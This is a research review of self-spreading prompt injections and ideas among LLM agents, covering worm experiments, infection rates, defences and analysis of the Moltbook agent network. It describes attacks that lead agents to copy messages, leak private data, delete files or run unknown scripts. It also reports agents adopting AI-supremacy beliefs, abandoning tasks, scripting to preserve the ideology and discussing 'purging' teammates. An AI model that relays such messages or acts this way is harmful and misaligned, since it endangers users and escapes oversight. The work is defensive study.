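In those games, a malicious player could influence only the opponents it met. A message that includes a request to pass it on can spread further, because each agent that receives it may send it to others. This can happen in two ways. A model may treat the request as an instruction and copy the text into its output, as in a prompt injection, even if it finds nothing persuasive in it. Or an agent may take up an idea, record it in its own notes and choose to tell other agents about it, usually in its own words.

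The difference between copying and retelling matters most for values. Copying gives every receiver the same text, while retelling can change an idea each time an agent rewrites it. Copying is also easier to measure, because experimenters can detect it by comparing two texts. To detect that an agent has adopted an idea, they have to decide what it must write or do to show that it holds the idea.

### Messages that models copy

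In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant to test a self-copying message. They named the message Morris II, after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. The assistant stores every email it receives. When the user wants a draft, software retrieves stored emails on similar subjects and adds them to the model's input. If one of those emails contains the message, the model may copy it into the draft, and the recipient's assistant then stores it too. The message also contained an instruction to reveal private information from the user's other emails.

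The tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the software retrieved 20 emails per draft, about one in five replies contained both the message and private information. The result was similar when the assistant expanded a user's draft. At that rate, each infected assistant would have to write to more than five uninfected ones, on average, for the number of infections to grow. The experiment assumed that users sent whatever the assistant wrote, but a user who read the draft could have seen the copied text.

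Most of the failures seem to have happened because the software didn't retrieve the message. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues made sure the software always retrieved it and passed the message through 20 mailboxes. The model copied it exactly and revealed private information more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the input. The rate also varied by model. With ten emails in the input, it stayed near 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

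Copying is easy to spot because the same passage appears in the model's input and output. A filter that looked for this overlap caught every infected draft in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones. Cohen and colleagues didn't test the filter against messages designed to evade it, and it would probably miss an idea that each agent retold in new words. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible, but that nobody had observed one spreading through public email systems.

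*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images, and each kept an album of up to ten images. In every round, software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce a particular harmful sentence. They gave this image to one of 256 agents, and after 15 to 17 rounds, 90% of the group had produced the sentence at least once.

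In a run with a million agents, almost all were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, this run started with the image in 1,024 albums. According to Gu and colleagues' formula, starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds even if every exposure had succeeded.

Agents could recover when newer images pushed the altered one out of their albums. In one version of the experiment, cutting the albums from ten images to two lowered the share of agents infected in round 16 from 78% to 54%. The infection would die out if the recovery rate were at least half the infection rate, which in this setup is the same as R being 1 or less.

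A text that tried to persuade agents to produce and spread harmful content infected none of them, so the success of the image is weak evidence of how easily agents would pass on an argument. The image also spread through a group in which half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on another model, InstructBLIP, but Gu and colleagues had tuned it to both models.

### Text in pipelines and simulated towns

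In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got text to spread through pipelines of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the message, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the first agent's output. The researchers compared a message that told each agent to copy it with one that did not.

When every agent could read the whole history, the request to copy raised the message's success rate by only about 14% for GPT-4o but roughly tripled it for GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying message was about 20% less successful than with full histories, but the version without the request rarely got past the second agent. Copying therefore matters most in pipelines that limit what each agent can read.

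The self-copying message succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5. Among the failures, GPT-4o ignored the message in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often failed because it made a mistake, such as copying the message incompletely, so its inability to do what the message asked partly protected it.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one carrier, the message reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Larger towns took fewer turns per resident, which the researchers describe as more efficient spread, but the same is true of any process in which the number of carriers can double each turn. With perfect transmission, a town of 10 would need at least four turns and a town of 50 at least six.

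The result also depended on the agents' memory. Before each conversation, software retrieved three memories, chosen partly by a score for importance. When the model rated the message on its merits, the score averaged 1.94 out of 10, and the infection soon died out. It spread rapidly only with a version of the message that also manipulated the score.

Saving a message to a file can make it return more reliably. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) report three-hop spread with no human action after the first message, even between agents built on different software. They stopped the spread with measures that included preventing agents from rereading files affected by untrusted text.

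### Labelling messages by origin

Labeling another agent's text might help if a model gives that text too much authority because it resembles a user's request. Lee and Tiwari had software put the sending agent's name before every message. This alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The result fits the earlier evidence that labels are unlikely to prevent transfer, because a label identifies who wrote a text but doesn't specify how a model should treat it.

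Labels worked much better when combined with other defences. Only 3% of attacks succeeded when the receiver was also told never to modify the user's instructions, and 16% succeeded when software also repeated the user's request around each agent's output. This may be because a rule protecting the user's instructions is more useful when the model can tell which instructions came from the user.

The most successful combination added a special symbol to text from other agents and let no attacks through. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack at first, but after Lee and Tiwari changed the message to get around it, 76% of attacks succeeded. Good results against a fixed set of attacks can therefore give false confidence. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might also defeat the label.

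### Beliefs in teams of coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and choose to spread. The first experiment used teams of six coding agents. Five shared a workspace, took tasks from a queue and kept private memory files. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it a belief and a strong drive to spread that belief.

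Two of the beliefs, that whales need protection and that the welfare of AI systems matters, were mostly benign. The harmful ones were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world, with separate versions for China, Germany and the United States. After 30 turns, another model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a conservation proposal. This scoring distinguishes adopting a belief from relaying it, which a test for copied words can't do.

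When the first agent could message the whole team, belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread with every model tested except DeepSeek, whose agents didn't write it to their memory files. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited ability, so it isn't good evidence that DeepSeek rejected the idea. In a comparison of Haiku and Gemini Flash, the benign beliefs spread with both models, while the harmful ones generally spread only with Gemini.

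The whale results are strong evidence of transfer, because agents assigned ordinary coding tasks would be very unlikely to start planning whale research without the messages. The evidence that interest in AI welfare transferred is less clear. When the researchers later let six agents post freely on a simulated social network, the agents often discussed consciousness and digital souls. Some of the interest in AI welfare could therefore have come from the models' built-in leanings once the conversation moved away from code.

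Adopting a belief could also change what agents did. In Gemini teams exposed to AI supremacy, some agents abandoned their tasks, wrote declarations into shared files and created scripts to keep the ideology in place. In one of 20 trials, an agent also sent a command to the cloud service running its workspace. Agents in Gemini teams exposed to harmful beliefs often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined them, even when both agents in the conversation had started without the belief.

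Much of the spread came directly from the first agent. In another topology, it could message only one teammate, and only that teammate could contact the others. Adoption was low in this topology because the belief usually didn't spread past that teammate, though in some trials it did. The researchers had developed the messages for the fully connected team, so messages designed to be relayed through a teammate might have spread further.

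### Spreading while the ideology fades

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired agents for short conversations. After each conversation, software wiped everything except the agents' files, and the newly infected agents met new partners. One file was part of the system prompt in every session, and the agents could edit it. This setup imitated OpenClaw, popular software for running autonomous agents.

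For chains about ideologies, the researchers kept an agent in the chain if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original belief had changed. They measured the belief separately by asking questions and scoring the answers from 0 to 2. One question about AI welfare tested whether a value affected an ordinary request, in which a user planned to shut down outdated AI agents and wanted advice on moving to a newer model. One infected agent replied that it was the wrong mind to advise on this, because its files described a commitment to treat other minds as having inherent worth.

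The messages from the coding teams did poorly here. Those about AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first receiver, and those about concern for whales faded out after a few hops. The messages about AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted ten hops, but their ideology scores were low and tended to fall.

The researchers then developed new messages for the chains. Some kept most of their ideology for ten hops, while others spread just as well but lost it. A message calling for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a custom of treating the next agent as real. One about American dominance became a claim that agents depend on the kind of computer system they run on. A message about AI supremacy merged with the instructions already in the receivers' files and ended up leaving it to humans to decide what the agents should do.

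Two processes contributed to the changes. Agents often added the message to their existing instructions instead of replacing them, which mixed the ideology with their general aim to be helpful. They also retold the message in their own words and tended to make it more acceptable to other agents. The second process resembles the pull of an attractor in a rewriting chain.

This explains why the ideology fades but not why the message keeps spreading. Versions without a request to be passed on drop out of the chain, so every surviving version contains one, whether or not it still contains the ideology. The experiment's rule for infection created this filter, but a real network would have a similar one, since agents can meet only the versions that others pass on. The number of infected agents could therefore be a poor measure of how many hold the original belief.

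Word-for-word copying preserved the ideology most effectively, and the messages that lasted best told agents to reproduce at least part of the text exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced the file in its system prompt with such a message, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was more reluctant and tended to keep the text in additional files. Even if an agent agreed to pass the message on, the ideology survived mainly because the agent copied it. No harmful ideology spread through chains of Haiku agents in any version.

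### Where the message is stored

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages that asked agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark files in a user's coding projects, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. For each action, they found messages that spread among both Haiku and Gemini Flash agents. An attempt to spread a message designed to steal secrets failed completely with Haiku but had some success with Gemini.

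The outcome depended on where the sender kept the message. These rates are for the requested actions, not the ideologies:

| Sender | Receiver infected | Sender failed to spread it | Receiver didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, which started with the message | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, message in the system-prompt file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, message in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

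Among later senders, 88% had the message in the file loaded into their system prompt. The other 12% had it elsewhere, and these agents often overlooked or dismissed it after waking up and never mentioned it to their partners. If cases where the sender failed are excluded, receivers took up the message 62%, 71% and 55% of the time. The low rate of 17% was therefore mostly due to agents not trying to spread the message, rather than receivers resisting it.

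At an infection rate of 55%, the number of carriers can grow if each reaches two new agents, but at 17% each has to reach six. Whether agents can edit their own system prompts could therefore determine whether a message spreads or dies out.

Infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop, because most agents copied the messages exactly. In longer tests, all four messages were still spreading after 20 hops. The messages about deleting files and marking code were mostly unchanged, but those about cryptocurrency and installing software had changed. Some of the changed versions infected more receivers than the originals in 50 new trials each. Such changes can therefore help a message spread, even when they would weaken an ideology. But the 20-hop test kept only the system-prompt file between conversations, so every surviving version had to be in that file, where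 it spread best.

### Which agents resist

More capable models weren't reliably safer. When the messages requested actions, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, although both had resisted AI supremacy in the coding teams. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its system-prompt file contained no instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the message started in its own system prompt, it removed the text and warned its partner. The researchers also failed to develop a message that would spread among Sonnet agents while requesting a harmless action, apparently because the model treated copying the message as harmful in itself.

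These comparisons favour models other than Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, because the researchers developed most of the messages for those two. A message developed for another model might succeed where these failed. The results also show that resistance to one kind of content doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

Agents with no task and no defined role were the most susceptible. Coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents kept working on their project files and didn't pass the message on. This protection might not last if an agent later had nothing to do. A defined personality didn't protect an agent, and one playing a pirate adopted a message in character.

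Describing the conversation as part of a social network also lowered infection rates considerably, because agents were more suspicious of a stranger's messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a simulated network where a message had to spread through public posts. Despite extensive attempts with Haiku and Gemini Flash, they found no message that infected an agent at the second hop. Some of the first agents to receive the message took it up, but other posts influenced what they wrote, and their own posts diluted it. The researchers had some success with Gemini only when an installation script wrote the message into the agent's files, so software did the copying. They also searched posts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found no clear case of sustained spread between agents.

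The most effective defence was a short warning in the system prompt. It told agents that some ideas promote their own spread and that they shouldn't comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. In the main comparison, no warned agent was infected, and some persuaded the infected sender to remove the message from its files.

The researchers then tried to develop messages that could overcome the warning, but none of the more than 150 they tested with Haiku spread beyond one hop. This is stronger evidence than a test with existing messages, but it covers only one model and one method of finding attacks. Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning works because every successful message needed an explicit request to be passed on, which a warned agent can recognise.

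The same explanation suggests that the warning would miss a slanted briefing, which contains no request to be passed on. An agent can spread the briefing's framing just by summarising it. The warning could also make agents refuse legitimate requests to hand work on, which many pipelines need. The tests measured how many infections the warning prevented but did not measure how much useful communication it blocked.

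### The recurring "viral persona"

Many of the messages shared a style that had little to do with their subjects. Whether they promoted whales or world domination, they tended to mention resonance and echoes, the persistence of consciousness, secret protocols, or agents as "nodes" in a network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "viral persona" and note its similarity to Lopez's Spiral Personas.

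One explanation is that the style helps messages spread, so selection favours it. Another is that the model writing the messages associates the style with spreading ideas. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, wrote the messages in most of the experiments. The researchers compared successful messages with new ones from Kimi that had not been selected for their ability to spread. Because the original instructions mentioned memory loss and persistence, the researchers also had Kimi write messages from instructions with most of that language removed.

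| Theme | New messages, original instructions | New messages, reworded instructions | Successful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming unity or convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |

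Selection made little difference to most themes. Compared with new messages written from the original instructions, no theme's frequency rose by more than nine percentage points, and convergence became much rarer. The style therefore seems to come largely from Kimi. When asked for self-spreading messages, four of the five other models the researchers tested also used many of these themes, but Llama 3.3 did not.

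The themes might still help. In the coding teams, removing them made messages less successful, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting a message while keeping some of the themes also reduced its success, but usually by less, so the drop wasn't only due to disturbing carefully developed wording. The results in the chains were less consistent. Removing the themes weakened most of the harmful ideological messages, but not the one about American dominance, and had little overall effect on messages requesting actions. Some new messages without much of the style also spread well.

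Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B and found a direction in the models' activations that distinguished messages in this style from plain versions. Strengthening activations along it made agents contact others more often. But the messages in this style may also have urged agents more strongly to spread them, and the direction could reflect that instead of the style. The researchers conclude that the themes probably help somewhat but aren't necessary, and they leave the reason for the association open.

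Since several models associate these themes with spreading ideas, Spiral Personas could also have arrived at them without copying each other.

### How limited is the risk?

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". In their experiments, beliefs and harmful instructions did spread through ordinary messages, sometimes over many hops. But such messages are difficult to develop, often fail with other models, and have little effect on agents given a short warning. On a social network where every agent can see every post, an attacker may also find it easier to flood the site than to rely on agents to spread a message.

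The researchers found the successful messages by searching for ones that spread, so an infection rate of 61% is little evidence of how an ordinary message would spread. The settings also made spread easier. Agents usually had little to do when they were activated, had a direct connection to one other agent, and could exchange messages over ten turns. They could also edit their own system prompts, which many real systems might not allow. In the more crowded simulated social network, messages spread poorly even though the researchers again searched for effective ones.

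Other limits could make the experiments understate the danger. The language model that developed the messages nearly always used explicit requests to spread them, so the search was unlikely to find subtler methods. The agents had few tools and short sessions. Agents that work together for months might trust each other more or have more chances to pass a message on. In a company where only one agent has access to sensitive data, a message that spreads might be the only way for an outsider to reach that data. The experiments also don't show how often such a message would arise by accident, because the researchers set out to create every one they tested.

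## Observation of a social network of AI agents

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, no experimenter controls what the agents read. This makes Moltbook a more realistic place to look for transfer, but also makes it much harder to tell why two agents write similar things.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with Reddit's layout of posts, threaded comments, votes and topic communities. People can read the site, but only agents are supposed to write on it. A person sets up each agent, usually with OpenClaw, chooses its model and can describe its personality in a file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that the agent then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. The steps include reading the feed and considering whether to comment or post. Agents running on many different models therefore receive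 the same instructions before they write anything.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook by 12 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 that had posted by 9 March. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% wrote nothing in the last two days of the 40-day study, although some may have returned later. The main datasets end by mid-March 2026, so they describe only Moltbook's first seven weeks.

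### Do agents adapt to what they read?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents until 28 February. They used software to score how similar in meaning each agent's writing was to its profile description. Only 5.8% of posts passed a threshold that 5% of randomly matched texts would also pass, so profiles had almost no relation to what agents posted. For comments, the figure was slightly higher, at 11.0%. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days.

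The fall in similarity between agents' posts and their profiles was larger after a success. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their profile after their most upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues suggest that social rewards drove this drift. But similarity was falling over time anyway, perhaps because agents start by introducing themselves. The site's content also changed abruptly on 9 February, when 96% of posts (356,389) were commands in mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens through Moltbook posts. An agent that started posting these commands would seem to drift from its profile even if nobody had upvoted it.

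Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested the effect of votes with a better comparison. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of about ten and checked whether each group moved towards the previous group's most popular posts and away from its least popular ones. When they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled votes, the result was almost the same, and both results were centred on zero. The two studies can both be right about what they measured, because an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards what earned votes. But if agents had learned from votes what to write about, the second study should have detected it.

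Li, Li and Zhou also ran the most direct test of transfer. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they measured how similar the agent's own posts were to it, using about 20 posts from before the comment and 20 from after. As a control, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The agents' posts became no more similar to the posts they had commented on than to the random ones.

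This is good evidence against large, lasting changes of subject, but the test could miss smaller effects. If a comment changed only the agent's next post, raising its similarity by 0.2, the average over 20 posts would rise by 0.01. Agents in *MoltNet* averaged seven posts each, so a test that needs about 40 posts per agent mostly covers unusually prolific ones. The test also measures general similarity in meaning, so an agent that often writes about working from home could switch from supporting it to opposing it and still get nearly the same score.

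The agents' writing styles show little sign of converging either. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal et al., 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same name over Moltbook's first two weeks. A classifier trained on 50 authors from each site identified the writer of a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. When it used only eight features of style, such as sentence length, it was right 48.6% of the time on Moltbook and 14.7% on Reddit. Agents apparently kept distinctive habits while sharing a site, as they would if a fixed prompt or model determined how they wrote.

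### Do comments respond to posts?

Most exchanges were very short. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in the thread, and that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. A classifier trained on human arguments found no argumentative link between 64.6% of comments and the text they answered. It labelled 34.2% as support and only 0.01% as disagreement.

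Some of the other evidence that comments were empty is weaker. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, which is too fast for most people but not for a language model. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that comments shared few words with the posts, giving the overlap as 3.2% in one place and 0.69% in another. Their measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, so a short comment on a long post will always score low. If a comment has 30 distinct words and half of them appear in a post with 120, the overlap is only 11%.

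The rate of disagreement also looks too low. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label comments, and it found hostility towards another agent in 3.6% of comments even on posts that contained none. Hostility isn't the same as disagreement, but a 360-fold difference between their rates suggests that at least one of the classifiers works poorly on this material.

Replies are a poor measure of transfer. An agent can read a post without replying and later repeat its framing elsewhere, or it can write a supportive reply that has no effect on what it writes afterwards.

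### Norms and warnings

Feng and colleagues looked for shared conventions in 189 communities by grouping similar posts and asking a language model whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. In 130 communities, at least one group did. But one prolific agent could produce such a group by repeating a template, without influencing other agents. In the communities that Goyal and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the content.

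Reactions to the mbc-20 flood are better evidence that agents responded to what was on the site. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of them were complaints. Since mbc-20 began on Moltbook, the agents can't have learned of it from their training. Some of their owners may have told them about it, but many of the complaints described the state of the feed. Information spread in this case, but the annoyance at spam could easily come from each model's own training. The complaints were also very few compared with the roughly 600,000 token posts.

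According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts by OpenClaw agents and found that about 18% contained language prompting others to act, while toxic responses were rare. Feng and colleagues add that these posts were significantly more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Manik and Wang describe this as norm enforcement, but developers train models to give safety warnings, so many agents could have replied this way without learning a norm from each other. The 18% may also include harmless tips, so it doesn't measure how often agents gave dangerous advice. Public replies also don't show whether any agent carried out an instruction on its owner's computer.

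### Conflict within threads

Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. The share of hostile comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9% after a hostile first comment, a pattern they call contagion.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also show hostility clustering in threads, although their conclusion seems to contradict this. They found that 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts, and concluded that much of the toxicity came from the commenters rather than from the posts. But only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic, so if comments were unrelated to posts, roughly 3% of toxic comments would appear under toxic posts. The observed share is about ten times that.

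A thread's subject could produce this clustering without contagion. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 35.6% of political content was toxic, compared with 0.5% of technical content. A political post may attract several hostile comments from agents that each react to the subject without reading the other comments. To test for contagion, researchers would need to compare threads on the same subject that differ only in the tone of the first message.

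### Self-spreading messages

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for messages that asked agents to pass them on. They found about 2,000 candidates from about 400 authors. A few agents drove each cluster of similar messages, and the cluster faded when those agents stopped posting. If each agent that spread a message had led more than one other agent to spread it, the message should have continued without its first promoters. Agents did try to spread messages this way, but they were not very successful, much as in the researchers' simulated social network.

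This search worked best for finding public messages that contained an explicit request. Nothing on the site would have shown that an agent had saved a message to its files without posting it, and ideas that agents retold in their own words would have been hard to recognise.

### Separating people from agents

The main objection to all of these findings is that people may have written or directed the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security failure exposed the site's database and let anyone post as any agent. Even without such access, an owner can tell an agent what to write.

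Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while intervals of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 22 hours give more than 1.5. Li treated agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

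Only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

The method probably misclassifies many autonomous agents, because the checklist lets an agent decide whether to post each time it wakes. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time, its expected score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts one in five times it wakes scores 0.89 without any human involvement, and it would have to post more than three in four times to score below 0.5. Automated programs that post in bursts can score higher still. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running, including one whose median interval between actions was 0.012 seconds. No person was prompting that agent one message at a time, although the study counted comments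 as well as posts, which Li did not.

Another problem is that a shutdown can make regular posting look irregular. Moltbook was offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted 20 times, exactly every four hours except for one 68-hour gap, would score almost 2 and count as highly irregular. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing this gap.

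Li nevertheless uses the shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to reconnect every agent, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts this by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did, which it uses to explain a jump in the autonomous share to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Because both kinds of agent depended on their owners to reconnect them, the order of return may mostly show which owners were paying attention.

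Even a perfect test of timing wouldn't identify who chose the content, because an owner can tell an agent once to promote a coin and leave it to post on schedule for weeks.

### The viral episodes

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and declared humanity obsolete. Li searched for the first post on each of six such themes, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

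| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably started by people |
| Stories about "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
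| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed evidence |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only 15.3% of the scored agents counted as autonomous. If the agents that started four themes had been drawn at random from all the scored agents, there would have been a 51% chance that none was autonomous.

The falls in frequency are also ambiguous. Li attributes stories about "my human" to the platform's instructions, yet they fell further than three of the themes attributed to people. The mix of posts also changed after the restart, with more promotion and much less casual conversation, which would reduce the share of many themes at once.

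Human involvement is still plausible, especially for the religion. Its founding post announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, and Li considers this a human joke. The viral posts can't be taken as proof that agents spontaneously developed beliefs, but the evidence is too weak to show who wrote most of them.

A theme that a person started can still spread between agents. If a person wrote the first Crustafarian post and other agents took up the religion after reading it, that would be transfer. On average, 91% of the material on these themes was in new posts and 9% in replies, which Li interprets as broadcasting by people rather than spread between agents. However, themes can also spread through new posts, because an agent can read one post and then write another. The dataset also contained every post but only 11.6% of comments, so it understates the share in replies.

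Li also reports that human influence faded faster along reply chains than the content of autonomous threads did. Li measured this by word count, though a short reply can still adopt a post's framing. In threads started by irregular agents, average length fell from 119 words in the post to 16 two levels down, while in the other threads it fell from 67 to 38.

### Why similar posts don't prove influence

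On Moltbook, at least four things can make agents write alike without reading each other. The first is a shared model. Two agents running on Claude may both write about memory and identity because Claude tends to. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude. The models behind nearly all the other agents are unknown, so researchers can't compare agents on the same model with agents on different ones among them.

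Shared instructions are another cause. Moltbook's files suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, and before the shutdown 17.2% of posts and comments used the phrase "my human" or a close variant. Every example post in those files was addressed to a community called "general", which ended up with 63.4% of all posts. An observer who didn't know about the files might have thought agents had learned either pattern from each other.

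Changes to the instructions could also alter the behavior of thousands of agents at once. Around 1 March, agents received a new checklist with an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. That comparison covers only four days after the change, so other causes are possible. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute an 88% fall in new agents' first-day activity to limits introduced on 8 February, but this explanation is doubtful. The limits allowed 20 comments, yet average comments fell from about 29 to 0.4. The mbc-20 flood also peaked on 9 February and probably brought in many accounts that only created or traded tokens.

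Posts also resemble each other when they share a topic, such as an outage. Li, Li and Zhou's same-day control partly accounts for this, but most of the other comparisons have no such control.

Finally, several accounts may belong to one person. Li found a cluster of 118 posts with identical text, all from accounts with very irregular timing. The number of people involved is also unclear. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues later counted 106,916 linked accounts on X, nearly all with only one agent each. But 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have created many of them.

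Communities can also look alike because the same agents write in several of them. This was the main reason the five Moltbook communities in Goyal and colleagues' sample seemed similar. In that sample, 33.8% of agents wrote in more than one community, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. A classifier correctly identified which Moltbook community a text came from 60.3% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 80.2% when they kept only agents that wrote in a single community.

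### The data that would separate the causes

The most useful record would show which model and version wrote each post and everything the agent had read beforehand, including the posts in its feed, its saved files, the current checklist and any message from its owner. Public data contain almost none of this. A comment shows that an agent probably received a post, but there is no record of the posts it received and ignored, so researchers can't calculate how often exposure has an effect.

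If each agent's model version were recorded, researchers could compare agents on the same version that did and didn't see a post. They could also check the owner's messages to see whether a person had asked for the topic. If an agent's complete input survived and its model were still available, they could delete one post from that input and rerun the agent many times, as in laboratory experiments.

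Moltbook itself could run the strongest test by showing a post to a random half of agents. Suppose 5,000 agents see a new argument and 5,000 don't, and 6% of the first group make the argument within a day, compared with 4% of the second. The 2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should have about the same mix of models, instructions, topics and owners' habits. Some agents in the second group might still see the argument in other agents' posts, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

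## What the findings mean for systems built from several models

Unlike the observers of Moltbook, someone who builds a system from several models can decide what each model reads and keep a copy of everything it writes. The builder has to choose which models to combine, what to pass between them, what to record and how to test the result.

### Mixing models

One argument for mixing different models is that some influences work on only one model. In Weckbecker and colleagues' chain, praise for a number led to lions only because Qwen associates that number with lions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed self-spreading messages that other models passed on. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game together, 18 of which gave a new code branch the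 same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Mixing models can also improve accuracy. On a formal logic test in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), eight agents running on several models scored as much as 14.28 points higher than eight running on the best single model. But models can correct each other only where their errors differ. If every model in a group leans towards home working, none is likely to argue against it.

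Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time. The stances of most of the nine models that De Marzo and colleagues tested also leaned in similar directions. Liu argues that models from different companies amplify each other's preferences when they act as evaluators, but coin flips produced effects of a similar size.

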